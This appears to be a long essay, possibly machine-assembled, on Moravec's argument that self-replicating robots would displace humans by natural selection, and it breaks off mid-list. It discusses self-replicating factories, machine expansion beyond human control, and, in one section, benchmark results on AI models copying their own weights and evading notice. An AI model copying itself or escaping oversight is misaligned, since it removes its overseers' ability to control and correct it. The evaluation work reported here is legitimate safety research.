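# The late-1990s argument that competing robots would displace humans by natural selection

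## The argument that robots would replace humans by outcompeting them

In the late 1980s and the 1990s, a handful of scientists and writers argued that intelligent machines would one day displace humans much as one animal species displaces another. The best-known version came from Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University. He expected machines to reach human ability, take over the building of their own successors, and then compete for raw materials, energy and room until people could no longer afford enough of these to survive. Displacement here means that humans lose the resources they live on, or their leading position, to machines that use those resources more effectively. On Moravec's account, ordinary competition would lead to this outcome if it went on long enough, even if no machine wanted it.

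The argument takes its logic from evolutionary biology and much of its detail from economics. The computer scientist Bill Joy (2000) introduced it to readers of Wired magazine in *Why the future doesn't need us*, where he quoted a passage by Moravec and treated it as a warning, though Moravec himself was far less alarmed.

### Moravec's career and books

Moravec built robots before he forecast their future. As a doctoral student at Stanford in the 1970s, he worked on the Stanford Cart, a camera-carrying vehicle the size of a card table that a large computer steered remotely. The Cart could find its way through an obstacle course, but Moravec later wrote in *Robots* that it needed five hours to cover 30 meters. In 1980 he helped found Carnegie Mellon's Robotics Institute.

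In the preface to his 1998 book, Moravec recalls concluding from his work on robot vision that humanlike performance would need about a million times more computing power. Each camera image contained a million points, and the computer at Stanford's artificial intelligence laboratory took hours to do the kind of two-eyed depth vision that a person does many times a second. John McCarthy, the laboratory's founder, held that existing computers lacked only the right programs. Moravec made his case in the science fiction magazine Analog in 1978 and spent the next twenty years revising it.

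*Mind Children* (1988), the first full revision, forecast humanlike performance in a ten-thousand-dollar personal computer within forty years, as part of a larger thesis that human culture was about to pass from people to machines. Such dates rest on simple arithmetic. In *Robots Inherit Human Minds*, Moravec (1994) estimated that matching the human retina would take a billion computations per second, then scaled that up to a whole brain, which would need the power of roughly a million personal computers of the day. Machine calculation had improved about a thousandfold every twenty years for most of the century, and at that rate a millionfold improvement would take forty years. This calculation covers only raw speed, and for the software Moravec relied on roboticists to add animal-like abilities a few at a time.

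*The Age of Robots* (Moravec, 1993), an essay that came between the two books, contains most of the social and evolutionary argument. It follows the consequences of cheap, capable machines from the first general-purpose "universal robots", through automated companies that support a retired humanity, to intelligences in space that nobody governs. Moravec reused the title for the fifth chapter of *Robot: Mere Machine to Transcendent Mind*, which Oxford University Press published in 1998, though some catalogues date it 1999. In that book he again predicted humanlike machines in forty years, this time in thousand-dollar computers. He also acknowledged one big error. The household robots he had hoped for in 1988 had not appeared, because the early companies found no customers.

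In *Preview of a new book by Hans Moravec*, his synopsis of *Robot*, Moravec suggests how humans could live comfortably in a fully automated economy, then adds that the robots could "displace us from existence" rather quickly. He calls the machines our progeny and thinks they should have the future.

### The argument in five steps

Moravec never set the argument out as a list. He scattered the pieces over several works, and in order they run as follows.

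1. Machines reach human ability, in physical work as well as in reasoning.
2. Machines build their own successors, so that people no longer have to design or make them.
3. Variants that expand leave more descendants. Machines differ from one another, and the kinds that gather more resources and produce more of their own kind become more common.
4. The machines compete with humans for matter, energy and space.
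5. Humans lose that competition unless something holds the machines back.

The passage that Joy quoted from Moravec's *Robot* briefly gives the last two steps of the argument. Moravec wrote that biological species "almost never survive encounters with superior competitors", and he offered the marsupials of South America as an example. He then argued that in a completely free market, robot industries would bid against each other for matter, energy and space, pushing prices beyond what any human could pay. He added that humans would probably have "some breathing room" because real markets are not completely free. Governments tax, and they could use the proceeds of robot labor to keep people in comfort, perhaps for a long time. His conclusion therefore depends on how long such restraints on the market last.

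The claim about expansion comes mostly from another part of Moravec's scenario. In *The Age of Robots*, companies on Earth answer to customers, tax collectors and law. Selection operates unchecked only in space, among what Moravec called "Exes", former humans and former company divisions that live outside human law and redesign themselves as they choose. He wrote that an Ex that falls behind its neighbors will probably become their raw material. In a 1995 Wired interview, archived by Elon University, Moravec connected the two settings by imagining a company that goes bankrupt and leaves its research division unsupervised in space. The result would be "self-sustaining, superintelligent wildlife" that turns the materials around it into more machines.

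The price argument could in principle work without evolution, because a rich enough bidder can outbid the poor whether or not it has descendants. But if every robot company stopped growing at some modest size, nothing would push prices beyond what humans could pay. Evolution gives a reason to expect that robot companies will keep growing without limit and that any restraint will come under pressure.

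### What natural selection requires

Natural selection changes a population when its members vary, pass on their traits and leave different numbers of descendants. Bacteria become resistant to antibiotics this way, without any planning. A drug kills most of the bacteria in a patient's infection, but a few happen to carry a trait that lets them survive. They multiply, their offspring inherit the trait, and the next patient catches a strain that the drug no longer kills.

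Moravec and others could apply the definition to machines because it does not require DNA or living tissue. It does not depend on merit either, because biologists define fitness as the average number of descendants or copies that a type leaves. By this measure, a poorly made robot that factories produce by the million is fitter than an excellent one that nobody copies.

Moravec's argument requires machines whose copies carry heritable variations, or at least companies and designs that behave like such machines. Taylor and Dorin's history of the subject, *Rise of the Self-Replicators* (2020), calls machines of this kind "evo-replicators" and distinguishes them from machines that can only make faithful copies of themselves. A population of perfect copiers could grow very large without becoming any better at competing.

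### Earlier versions of the idea

The English writer Samuel Butler applied Darwin's theory to machines in 1863, less than four years after *On the Origin of Species* appeared, while he was farming sheep in New Zealand. He published *Darwin Among the Machines* as a letter to a Christchurch newspaper under the name Cellarius, and proposed in it that people were creating their own successors as rulers of the Earth. Butler wrote that machines still relied on people to reproduce them, and that usefulness to humans had shaped machines as natural selection shapes animals and plants. He ended by calling for the destruction of every machine. Scholars still disagree about whether he meant to support Darwin's theory or criticize it.

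A few years later Alfred Marshall, who became a famous economist, went further in a paper for a Cambridge discussion club. Taylor and Dorin's chapter *Babbage Meets Darwin* quotes his description of a machine that makes others like itself, with small accidental differences. Those best suited to their surroundings would find fuel most easily and keep running longest. This description includes all three conditions, but the paper was not published until 1994, so it could not have influenced *Mind Children*.

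Moravec started from a theory about the origin of life by the chemist A. G. Cairns-Smith, who had suggested that the first things on Earth to reproduce and evolve were crystals of clay. Organic molecules clung to the crystals and survived because they helped them to grow. In time some of those molecules became able to copy themselves, far better than the clay could, and replaced it. Cairns-Smith called this a "genetic takeover". At a workshop on artificial life at Los Alamos, Moravec (1987) argued in *Human Culture* that a second takeover was under way. Culture had developed because it helped human genes, as the organic molecules had helped the clay, and it was now moving into libraries and computers. In *Mind Children*, Moravec described the last stage, when machines can maintain, reproduce and improve themselves and human DNA "will find itself out of a job".

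The clay theory is a weaker precedent than Moravec's use of it suggests. Tim Tyler's *A. G. Cairns-Smith*, a collection of references to the theory, includes an assessment by the biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry. They accepted that clay crystals multiply, since a crystal can grow, break and grow again. But a crystal has heredity only if the pattern of flaws in its lattice passes to the new crystals, and nobody had convincingly shown that it does. The physicist Paul Davies, in the same collection, finds very little experimental support for the clay theory but still considers the principle of takeover sound. His view seems about right. Cairns-Smith described how a helper could outgrow the thing it helps, but there is no firm evidence that this has ever happened.

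The other half of Moravec's premise, that culture now changes faster than genes do, has found more support. Waring and Wood, researchers at the University of Maine, have developed a theory that human inheritance is shifting from DNA to culture, partly because culture allows quicker adaptation. Their theory is about humans, though, and doesn't include Moravec's idea of a culture that carries on without them.

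The argument closest to Moravec's came from the physicist J. Doyne Farmer and his co-author Alletta Belin. In *Artificial Life* (Farmer and Belin 1990), an essay that appeared in print in 1991, they expected that within fifty to a hundred years people would design organisms able to reproduce and evolve. They thought computer viruses did not yet meet this standard. Viruses copied themselves readily, but a random change to their code almost always ruined them, so new kinds came from human programmers.

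Two of Farmer and Belin's points strengthen the argument. They thought economic incentives made artificial life unavoidable, whether or not anybody studied it as a science. They also explained why it would evolve quickly. A giraffe cannot pass on a neck it has lengthened by stretching, but an intelligent machine could see that a longer neck would be useful and design the next model to have one. Farmer and Belin called this Lamarckian evolution, after the naturalist who believed that animals inherit traits their parents acquire. They wrote only briefly about displacement itself, saying that competition with humans might follow once artificial organisms equaled or surpassed humans in complexity, and that no species has lasted forever.

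George Dyson borrowed Butler's title for his history of computing, *Darwin Among the Machines* (1997). According to Suber's *Review of George Dyson, Darwin Among The Machines*, the book argues that all intelligence is collective and that a global intelligence is now emerging from the links among people and their machines. Times Higher Education's *Perfection in grenade throwing* quotes Dyson's claim that Butler had foreseen something like the World Wide Web. Because people are components of Dyson's evolving system, his book supports the idea that machine intelligence could evolve without anyone designing it whole, but gives much less support to the idea that machines and humans would end up as rivals.

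### Why the late 1990s were receptive

According to Moravec's *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, the computing power that a given sum would buy doubled roughly every year in the 1990s, compared with every eighteen months in the 1980s and every two years before that. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. The internet was spreading into homes and businesses during an investment boom, which made talk of evolving networks sound less fanciful. Salon's *Will the Net spawn intelligent life?* (1997) presented Dyson's book as an alternative to the old hope that artificial intelligence would emerge fully formed from a laboratory.

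Publishers and magazines also drew attention to the argument. In 1995 Wired predicted, in a headline that Elon University preserves, that robots would displace people as the dominant form of life. Dyson's book came out in 1997, Moravec's *Robot* at the end of 1998 and the inventor Ray Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* soon after. Moravec's web page lists eighteen reviews of *Robot*, including ones in Nature, The New York Times and The Washington Post. The Futurist's *Robots* (1999) repeated the evolutionary claim that robot corporations would reproduce and redesign themselves, and that humans might end up like animals in a nature preserve. This publicity, along with faster chips and a chess victory, explains the size of the audience. The chips and the chess victory are only limited evidence for the argument, since they bear on whether machines will reach human ability and hardly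 at all on the steps after that.

### Two arguments often confused with this one

A related argument holds that one machine, or a few, might form a plan to seize power and carry it out. The danger then depends on the goals and abilities of the particular machines involved, and the natural safeguard is to build them properly or keep them confined. Moravec allowed that accident or human malice might produce a "rogue robot or corporation" with unpleasant goals, and he expected the law-abiding robot companies to join forces and suppress it. Competition could displace humans without any rogue, because the price of energy in the free-market passage would rise even if every company were honest and meant no one harm.

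The other related argument is that people will drift into dependence on machines. Its best-known statement from the period came from Theodore Kaczynski, the mathematician whose bombs killed three people in the United States. Kurzweil printed the passage in his book, and Joy quoted it from there. Kaczynski expected people to leave more and more decisions to machines because the machines decided better, until society became too complicated for humans to run and switching the machines off would amount to suicide. He stated that he was not suggesting people would deliberately hand over power or machines would seize it. This dependence could develop with a single system that never copied itself, and people might be well fed throughout. Unlike displacement by natural selection, it involves no inheritance or competition for resources.

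The argument in *Robot* and Kaczynski's argument fail under different conditions. People who kept the skills to run their own affairs would avoid the dependence on machines that Kaczynski described, but they might still be unable to afford land and energy in a market full of robots. The two arguments are easily confused because Butler's letter had already combined the evolution of machines with human servitude, and Joy introduced the passage from *Robot* as support for Kaczynski's reasoning.

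## Machines that build copies of themselves

Moravec's argument begins with machines that reproduce. As long as people design, build and pay for every robot, they decide how many there will be. They would lose that control if robots could self-replicate, that is, make copies that can themselves make copies. John von Neumann showed in the 1940s that a machine can do this in principle. Engineers haven't settled whether real machines could do it starting from rock and sunlight.

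### Von Neumann's constructor

John von Neumann, who helped to design the first electronic computers, was puzzled by two facts that seemed to conflict. Animals and plants produce offspring as complicated as themselves, and over the ages more complicated ones. Machine tools turn out things simpler than themselves. In lectures at the University of Illinois in 1949, which appeared in print in 1966, von Neumann, in *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata*, described a machine that escapes this limit. It floats among an unlimited supply of loose parts, such as girders, switches, artificial muscles and devices for joining and cutting, and it has four components:

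- a constructor, which reads a description of any machine and builds that machine from the loose parts;
- a copier, which duplicates descriptions;
- a controller, which switches the constructor and the copier on and off in the right order;
- a description, in the form of a chain of parts that encodes building instructions in binary digits, like a punched tape.

Suppose the chain describes the constructor, copier and controller. The controller starts the copier, which turns the one chain into two. The constructor then builds a new constructor, copier and controller, using up one of the chains. Finally, the controller attaches the remaining chain to the new machine and cuts the two machines apart. The offspring has everything its parent began with and can repeat the process. In this version, the parent is left without a description and cannot reproduce again. Arthur Burks, who edited the lectures,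 noted that making three chains instead of two would solve the problem.

The constructor has to follow the chain to build the offspring, and the copier has to duplicate the chain so that the offspring has instructions and can reproduce too. This double use of the description also answers an old objection, that a machine containing its own description would need a description of that description, and so on forever. The chain has to describe only the three working components, not itself, because the copier duplicates it link by link without interpreting it. Cells do much the same with DNA, reading genes to make proteins and separately copying the whole molecule, though biologists worked this out only after von Neumann's lectures.

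Von Neumann could have let the machine inspect itself and copy what it found. But a machine's parts connect in every direction, so it is hard to keep track of which ones have been inspected, while a chain of instructions is easy to copy from end to end. More importantly for Moravec's argument, Von Neumann let the chain also describe an additional device that the machine builds along with its offspring. A random change to the instructions for the constructor, copier or controller will usually leave the next generation sterile, but a change to the instructions for the additional device passes to all later generations. According to *Von Neumann and Natural Selection*, he knew of simpler ways for a thing to copy itself and chose this one because he wanted machines that could evolve.

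Von Neumann's result concerns only how a self-copying machine is organized. He guessed that a machine would need millions of simple parts before it could produce anything as complicated as itself, and he put off the question of energy. He also admitted that by taking finished parts for granted he had thrown "half of the problem out the window", and perhaps the more important half.

### Closure

Full self-replication requires making the parts as well as assembling them. Freitas and Gilbreath (1982), in *Advanced Automation for Space Missions*, the proceedings of a 1980 NASA summer study, give the example of a robot that reproduces by plugging a fuse into another robot that is otherwise complete. The task is very easy, but only because the surroundings supply almost everything. Engineers measure this dependence by closure, the share of its own parts that a factory can make. Full closure is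 demanding because, as *Are self replicating machines feasible* points out, the factory must make every component of itself and every tool needed to make those components.

A factory that weighs 100 tons and has 95 percent closure by weight needs 5 tons of outside parts for each copy it builds. If every factory builds one copy a year, a single factory becomes 2³⁰ factories, or about 1.07 billion, after 30 years. The copies built in the last year alone would need roughly 2.7 billion tons of imported parts.

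If suppliers can deliver only 5,000 tons of parts a year, enough for 1,000 copies, the doubling lasts about ten years, until there are around 1,000 factories. After that, the total grows by 1,000 a year and reaches about 21,000 in year 30, instead of a billion. Whoever supplies the missing 5 percent can therefore set the pace of growth.

Eliminating the last imports is difficult because each new machine that fills a gap has parts of its own, which may require still more machines. Freitas and Gilbreath's test is whether making each part requires, on average, fewer than one new part that the factory does not yet have. If so, the list of missing parts eventually ends and full closure is possible; otherwise it never ends. Human industry as a whole passes this test, since the world's machines, with people running them, make all the world's machines. Nobody knows how small a self-sufficient set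 of machines could be, but Moravec's argument doesn't depend on a small one. It requires only that a whole economy of robots reach closure together, even if no single robot could build another.

### NASA's lunar factory

The NASA study remains one of the most detailed attempts to design a factory with full closure. The design starts with a 100-ton "seed" that would land on the Moon and unpack itself into a disk 120 meters across under a roof of solar cells. Robots would dig up lunar soil, a chemical plant would extract the useful elements, and other sections would cast, finish and assemble the parts. Freitas and Gilbreath put the seed's power needs at 1.7 megawatts and assumed it could produce 100 tons of its own components in a working year. They called such numbers crude, and their estimates for the separate subsystems add up to totals of 63 to 146 tons and 0.47 to 11.5 megawatts.

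Earlier studies of manufacturing in space had settled for 90 to 96 percent closure and imported the rest as "vitamin parts", light but hard-to-make items such as microchips and ball bearings. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) explains that the lunar team aimed for 100 percent closure in materials, parts and energy, and that its seed included a 7-ton plant for making chips. The designers allowed more outside help with information, so people on Earth could have controlled some or all of the work.

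The factory could supply all of its own materials only because the team avoided rare elements. A factory built from the 84 elements that American industry uses would have to process 2,984 kilograms of lunar soil for each kilogram of product. The team's design used 18 elements and needed 45 kilograms. Both could get more than 90 percent of their materials from 14 kilograms or less, so most of the digging would go toward the last few percent.

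The study's most dramatic claim is that after 18 years of uninterrupted growth the factory could produce more than 4 billion tons a year, roughly the industrial output of all humanity at the time. The accompanying table, however, gives 3.7 billion tons. It also counts in working years, each of which takes two calendar years, so the growth would take 36 calendar years. This is presumably because a solar-powered factory on the Moon would spend half its time in darkness.

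A more important weakness is the assumed rate of growth. The large figure comes from what the study calls "fast-exponential" growth, in which all existing factories work together on each new copy and every new machine is put to use at once. Capacity then grows about 2.7-fold in each working year. With ordinary doubling, the same table gives 13 million tons after 18 working years, about 280 times less. (The text also has a formula that makes output depend on the logarithm of the number of factories. This is a slip, and the table correctly multiplies the number of factories by 100 tons.)

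Even ordinary doubling would turn one seed into more than a thousand factories in 22 calendar years. The doubling could not continue indefinitely, because about 3 billion seeds would cover the Moon's surface. The billion factories in the earlier example would cover a third of it, and after two more doublings they would no longer fit. The study makes a reasonable case that physics and chemistry allow a self-replicating factory. It is weaker evidence about speed, since the one-year copying time was an assumption and nobody has built such a factory.

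### Moravec's four generations of robots

People could run a lunar factory from Earth, but then its growth would still depend on them. Moravec forecast machines that could take over their work. In *The Age of Robots*, he expected mass-produced "universal robots" to improve through four generations, and he gave each a date and a processing speed in millions of instructions per second (MIPS). In 1999 he raised all four speeds.

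| Generation | Dates (1993 forecast) | MIPS (1993) | MIPS (1999) | New ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2000–2010 | 1,000 | 5,000 | Moving about, seeing and handling objects |
| Second | 2010–2020 | 30,000 | 100,000 | Learning from success and failure |
| Third | 2020–2030 | 1,000,000 | 5,000,000 | Rehearsing tasks in a simulated world |
| Fourth | 2030–2040 | 3,000,000 | 100,000,000 | Reasoning |

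In *The Universal Robot*, an earlier version of the forecast, Moravec explains the first three stages with a robot that makes beef Stroganoff in a cramped kitchen. A first-generation robot keeps banging its elbow on a cabinet until someone moves it or changes its program. After enough collisions, a second-generation robot learns to chop with the other hand. A third-generation robot has its collisions in a simulation, so it cooks correctly the first time. The fourth generation adds a reasoning program that works on the simulation, which gives the robot most human abilities.

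Moravec expected robots to take over their own production gradually. He suggests assembling other robots as one of the light jobs for the first generation. He expected that by about 2025, factory supercomputers would take a robot's design from a database and work out the steps by which third-generation robots could assemble it, much as von Neumann's constructor builds a machine from the description on its chain. Fourth-generation robots would accept goals as broad as "make more robots" or "make a smarter robot" and do the planning themselves. Companies could also send small "seed" colonies to asteroids, where they would use local materials and energy to grow to almost any size. Moravec does not estimate what a seed would weigh or what it would have to import. In his account, these colonies later give rise to the machines that live in space beyond human control.

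The speeds in the forecast are rough estimates. In the 1993 essay, Moravec estimated that imitating a whole brain would take ten trillion operations a second, more than three times the speed he gave his humanlike robots. In *Rise of the Robots*, a 1999 article for Scientific American, he raised the estimate to 100 trillion. Both estimates multiplied the same figure for the retina, a billion operations a second, but he increased the multiplier from 10,000 to roughly 100,000, which he now based on the weight of the brain compared with that of the retina's circuitry. In the article, he expects a freely moving machine with human intellectual abilities by 2040 and says that robots will start to rival human intelligence by 2050. His estimate for the brain rose tenfold without a new measurement of the retina, but this would delay the forecast by only a few years if computing power kept doubling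 every year or two.

### Robots that make robots

Robots have helped to make robots for more than forty years. Freitas and Zachary (1981) reported that the Japanese company Fujitsu FANUC planned to open a plant near Lake Yamanaka where industrial robots would make other robots with almost no human intervention. The company expected to make about $70 million worth of robots and other equipment in the first year with a staff of 100, and $300 million worth after five years with a staff of 200, less than a tenth of the staff an ordinary machine factory would need. The plans covered only the final stages of production, machining and assembly, so the plant would still have to get its metals and chips from elsewhere.

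In 2000 Hod Lipson and Jordan Pollack of Brandeis University automated the design of simple robots and most of their manufacture. *Automatic Design and Manufacture of Robotic Lifeforms*, published in Nature, described a program that built a population of 200 simulated machines from bars, motors and artificial neurons, repeatedly varying the designs and keeping those that crawled farthest. After several hundred generations, a 3D printer produced the bodies of some of the winners, people snapped in the motors, and the robots crawled across a real surface. The experiment showed that a computer could design a working robot with very little human help. The robots could only crawl, so they had no part in making the next ones.

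In March 2025 the American company Figure announced a factory called BotQ, where it planned to have its humanoid robots help build more humanoids. Even if that plan fully succeeds, it will automate only assembly and leave mining, refining and chipmaking to other industries. Robots have taken on more of the work of building robots since 1980, but they are still far from the closure that the NASA team hoped for.

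### AI models that copy themselves

An AI model is software, so it is much easier to copy than a factory. It consists largely of a file of numbers, called its weights, and anyone with the file and a suitable computer can run another copy. Researchers have therefore started to test whether a model could copy itself and run the copies without help.

In April 2025, the AI Security Institute, a British government body, introduced *RepliBench*, a benchmark that divides the problem of self-replication into 20 groups of tasks. The best model had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts in 15 of the groups, and in 9 when tested on the hardest versions of the tasks. The *RepliBench* paper concluded that the models did not yet pose a credible threat of self-replication but were improving rapidly.

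The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, shows scores rising quickly on the 11 of the 20 groups it covers. The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5 percent of the time, and by summer 2025 two models had passed 60 percent. They did best on the early stages, such as obtaining computing power, and struggled to set up copies and keep them running. The institute thought they were unlikely to succeed under real conditions, where a model would have to complete all the stages in sequence without anyone noticing. It also warned that even a perfect score would not prove that a model could copy itself in the real world, or that it would try.

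Wizwand's *Autonomous replication on target-1 (citrusdrop) API model runs* (2026), a table on a website that collects benchmark scores, gives more recent results on whether models produce a working copy. It covers six models tested against one target. Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, produced a copy that responded in 6 percent of runs. Claude Opus 4.5, released that November, did so in 16 percent, and Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, in 81 percent. GPT-5.4 succeeded in 33 percent, while GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 never did. These rates seem to leave out runs in which the model refused, which GPT-5.4 did more than half the time. With one target and about 40 counted runs for most models, the table is weak evidence about what would happen on the open internet. But it suggests that the later stages of replication, where models struggled in 2025, no longer reliably stop them. Several stronger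 models have been released since.

A model that copies itself depends on ready-made parts, much like von Neumann's machine. It needs finished computers and cannot make the chips, buildings or power stations it runs on. In terms of closure, it can supply its own information but not its own matter or energy. Its copies could spread very quickly through existing computers, but their total number would depend on how many computers people build and how well they guard them.

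### Reasoning came before physical skill

Moravec expected robots to master physical work first and general reasoning last. By late 2026, progress has come in almost the opposite order. AI models solve research problems in mathematics and write much of the software at the companies that develop them, while general-purpose household robots are still rare and unreliable.

Some of his forecasts held up well. In a talk at Stanford in 2000, transcribed by organism.earth, he described a robot vacuum cleaner that would map a home, clean it when nobody was there and empty itself at a docking station. He hoped it would arrive before 2010. Such machines are now common, although they took somewhat longer to gain all these features. He also thought that robots with arms might be doing almost any simple chore by about 2010, but sixteen years later they still aren't.

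Slow computers do not explain the delay. Nvidia's RTX 5090, a graphics card that went on sale in January 2025, performs about 100 trillion simple arithmetic operations a second. These are not quite the same as the instructions Moravec counted, but the comparison suggests that the hardware for his fourth generation arrived about five years before his earliest date for it. According to his table, a robot with a tiny fraction of that power should be able to do housework. Physical skill evidently also needed something that his estimates based on computing power left out, perhaps better training data, hands or sensors.

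He recognized in the 1993 essay that reasoning is much easier than seeing and moving, and that people think otherwise only because evolution has made them so good at seeing and moving. But he mistakenly thought a program would need a robot's simulation of the physical world before it could reason about everyday life, so he placed simulation in the third generation and general reasoning in the fourth. Language models acquired much of this ability from text, without a body.

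Machines are starting to help design their successors well before they can build them. Companies that develop AI models already use them in research on the next ones. This supports the design part of Moravec's second step, but construction still depends on people, who run the mines, chip plants and power stations. Better AI might end that dependence sooner by designing better robots, but the slow progress of household robots since 2000 is a reason not to assume this will happen quickly.

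## Why selection would favor machines that expand

Moravec next argues that if machines become able to build their own successors, the kinds that expand will become the common ones. This requires only that some machines multiply faster than others and that their copies do the same. Nobody has to design the machines for growth, and most of them need not have growth as a goal.

### A small difference in growth rates

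Suppose 99 percent of a population of self-copying machines belong to types that grow by 5 percent per period. The other 1 percent belong to a lineage that grows by 7 percent, perhaps because it puts slightly more of its income into new factories. Each period, the ratio of fast-growing machines to slow-growing ones rises by a factor of 1.07/1.05, or about 1.9 percent. The fast-growing lineage makes up half the population after about 244 periods and 99 percent after about 487.

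The slow machines never become fewer. When their share has fallen to half, there are about 148,000 times as many of them as at the start. A smaller advantage only delays the result. If the fast lineage grew by 5.2 percent per period instead of 7, it would need about 2,400 periods to reach half of the population.

This works only if the difference in growth rates lasts. The descendants of the fast machines must faithfully inherit whatever makes them fast, and the slow types must not pick it up. If the slow types did copy it, the fast lineage would stay at 1 percent of the population, but the whole population would grow by 7 percent, so fast growth would have spread by imitation instead. There must also be no central authority that caps the fast lineage. The philosopher Nick Bostrom later proposed roughly that kind of cap as a remedy. It is uncertain whether real machines would meet these conditions.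 They would also need a great deal of room, because by period 487 the fast lineage would be about 200 trillion times its original size.

### Moravec's ecology in space

Moravec expected machines to find that room beyond Earth. In *The Age of Robots*, he argues that two pressures would push companies off the planet. Voters would heavily tax large or dangerous facilities, while competition for customers would force companies into enormous research projects. An asteroid offers cheap energy and plenty of space, and sunlight and vacuum suit machines much better than people. Humans would keep control at first. A company's research division in space would send its designs to Earth, and the parent company would send back news of what customers want.

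Then some of the parent companies fail, and their orphaned divisions no longer have customers to serve or taxes to pay. Their software still contains the laws that humans built into it, but those laws rarely apply, and they matter less and less as the divisions rewrite themselves without human voters to direct them. Former humans join them, and the two kinds of Ex trade design ideas until they are hard to tell apart.

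The Exes specialize. Some defend territory near the planets, close to the Sun, or among the comets, and others leave for nearby stars. They trade inventions, skills and entire personalities. Large ones sometimes divide or send out seed colonies. Parasites live off the rest, and many of them began as parts of larger beings. Moravec compares the scene to pond water under a microscope, except that the creatures could be as large as planets.

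He expected most conflicts to end in a compromise, a joint venture or a merger rather than war. In *Superhumanism*, his 1995 Wired interview with Charles Platt, he explained that "fighting wastes energy, and a third entity can eat the pieces." Neighbors could still absorb an Ex that fell behind, and they might also absorb humans who left Earth late, although some of those humans could negotiate the terms beforehand.

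Even an Ex whose goals require only one small asteroid has a reason to grow. To avoid being absorbed, it has to be useful to its neighbors or strong enough to resist them, and strength takes matter and energy. In his synopsis of *Robot*, Moravec calls machines that serve people "tame" and those beyond human control "wild", and he writes that the future belongs to the wild ones.

### Selection among beings that redesign themselves

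An Ex that can rebuild itself might seem to have escaped natural selection. Animal species change a little at a time, so none could suddenly grow an iron skeleton. Moravec thought Exes would make such leaps routinely, much as engineers replaced the vacuum tubes in radios with transistors but kept the circuit design. Exes would spread "less by reproduction than reconstruction" and could correct a flaw before it killed them.

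He expected intelligence to replace random mutation as the main source of new designs, but held that Darwinian selection would remain "the final arbiter" because foresight is limited. An Ex planning a new version of itself has to guess how that version will do among neighbors that may be more complex than it is and are also redesigning themselves. Prototypes reveal only the problems that show up quickly. Some sensible-looking changes will therefore be fatal, and the Exes that happen to choose well will found the next generations.

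Moravec also described what such beings would inherit. Because they cannot foresee everything, they would keep principles that have worked in the past. He imagined each Ex dividing its mind into a detailed design, which it changes often, and a "constitution" of general principles, which it deliberately leaves unquestioned. He called constitutions "both the DNA and the moral code of the postbiological world". Occasionally an accident or long study would alter a constitution, or one Ex would adopt part of another's. Exes with more effective constitutions would slowly become more numerous, and those with very bad ones would die out.

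The growth example requires lasting differences, which constitutions would provide. A detailed design might change too often to count as an inherited trait, but a principle such as "settle any free asteroid within reach" could survive thousands of redesigns.

The argument from limited foresight is a convincing reason to expect selection to continue, because however clever an Ex becomes, it still has to predict rivals that are just as clever. But it leaves open which constitutions would win. Moravec named aggressiveness, fecundity, generosity, contentment and wanderlust as traits whose long-term effects would be hard to predict. Contentment might do well if ambitious Exes kept ruining themselves through miscalculation. The reasons to expect expansion are that growth compounds while there is room, and that strong Exes can keep absorbing weak ones after the room runs out.

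### Whether reputation would protect humans

Moravec also expected decency to survive. Humans can keep up relationships with about two hundred people, he wrote, but an Ex could remember its dealings with billions of others. A cheat would soon run out of partners, and because it might live indefinitely, it would lose far more in future business than it gained by cheating. He thought former companies would keep much of their corporate law and former humans would mostly remain decent, since they would have no good reason to become psychopaths.

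This is a reasonable argument for fair dealing among Exes, though Moravec weakens it in *Bodies, Robots, Minds*, where he expects established Exes to take over their neighbors' space through "force, threat, or convincing promises". Some would give others useful information with a hidden slant that turns them to the giver's purposes. He adds that the more powerful minds would almost always have the advantage.

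Humans would get much less from the reputation system, because it protects those whose future business is worth having. *Bodies, Robots, Minds* itself explains why human business would be worth little. In an economy of fast software, a human mind would be slow and expensive because it would need everything translated into sights, sounds and objects. A few people might earn a living from art with a human flavor. The rest would have to replace their minds part by part with purchased programs, until they became AIs themselves.

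Exes might still judge each other by how they treat the helpless, since any of them could become weaker than a neighbor. An Ex that was cruel to humans would then lose some of its partners. But this would happen only if other Exes saw humans as a relevant case. Moravec compares the distance between the superminds' concerns and ours to the distance between ours and those of bacteria, and people don't shun each other for killing bacteria. An Ex could also keep all its promises and still take all the sunlight and metal not covered by a contract.

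Moravec did not rely on reputation to save humanity. He told Platt that the machines in space would eventually be tempted to use the Earth, and that he did not think humanity would last long after that. Fehlinger's *Re: Disquieting transhumanism* (2001), a mailing-list post, quotes a similar prediction from *Robot* that something in the Ex ecology would sooner or later "come back to bite".

### Hanson's model of the frontier

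Moravec described all this without equations. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, modeled one part of it mathematically in *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson, 1998), the outer edge of a wave of settlers spreading from star to star. The basic idea also appears in his *The Great Filter*, which argues that colonists who travel too slowly, stay too long or choose not to replicate "become outnumbered by others". Hanson wanted to know why astronomers see no sign of alien civilizations, but he thought the model might also describe our own descendants.

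In the model, a "seed" lands at an "oasis", such as a star, and grows into a colony, which later launches its own seeds toward stars farther out. Let R be the resources the colony has for seeds, C the resources each seed requires, and A the number of seeds it must launch for one to survive the journey. On average, the colony has R/(C × A) successors. Its lineage advances at speed x/T, where x is the distance a seed travels and T is the time from one landing to the next, including the years spent growing.

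Suppose a colony grows for 100 years, then launches 1,000 seeds at half the speed of light toward stars 100 light-years away, and two survive. The flight takes 200 years, so each generation takes 300 years and the line advances at a third of the speed of light. A rival launches after 50 years, when it can make only 500 seeds. One of them survives on average, which is enough to continue the line, and the rival's line advances at 40 percent of the speed of light. It reaches stars 10,000 light-years away 5,000 years sooner.

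Likewise, any line at the front with more than one surviving successor could give up the extra ones to launch earlier or fly farther, and so pull ahead. The leading edge therefore settles at the highest speed at which each colony still has one successor on average. The colonists put almost everything they produce into the journey, and nearly all their seeds die on the way.

Colonists at the front would also be willing to use far more resources to make each seed tougher. If the danger is the same in every light-year, doubling a seed's hardness reduces the number of seeds needed to its square root. If a trillion ordinary seeds were needed for one to arrive, a million seeds twice as hard would be enough, or a thousand seeds four times as hard. Colonists could therefore justify using up to a million times as many resources on each seed to double its hardness once.

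The result depends on several assumptions:

- Colonists have varied values, or values that can change, and each colony is free to act on its own.
- Nobody enforces property rights in unsettled stars, so each one goes to whoever lands first.
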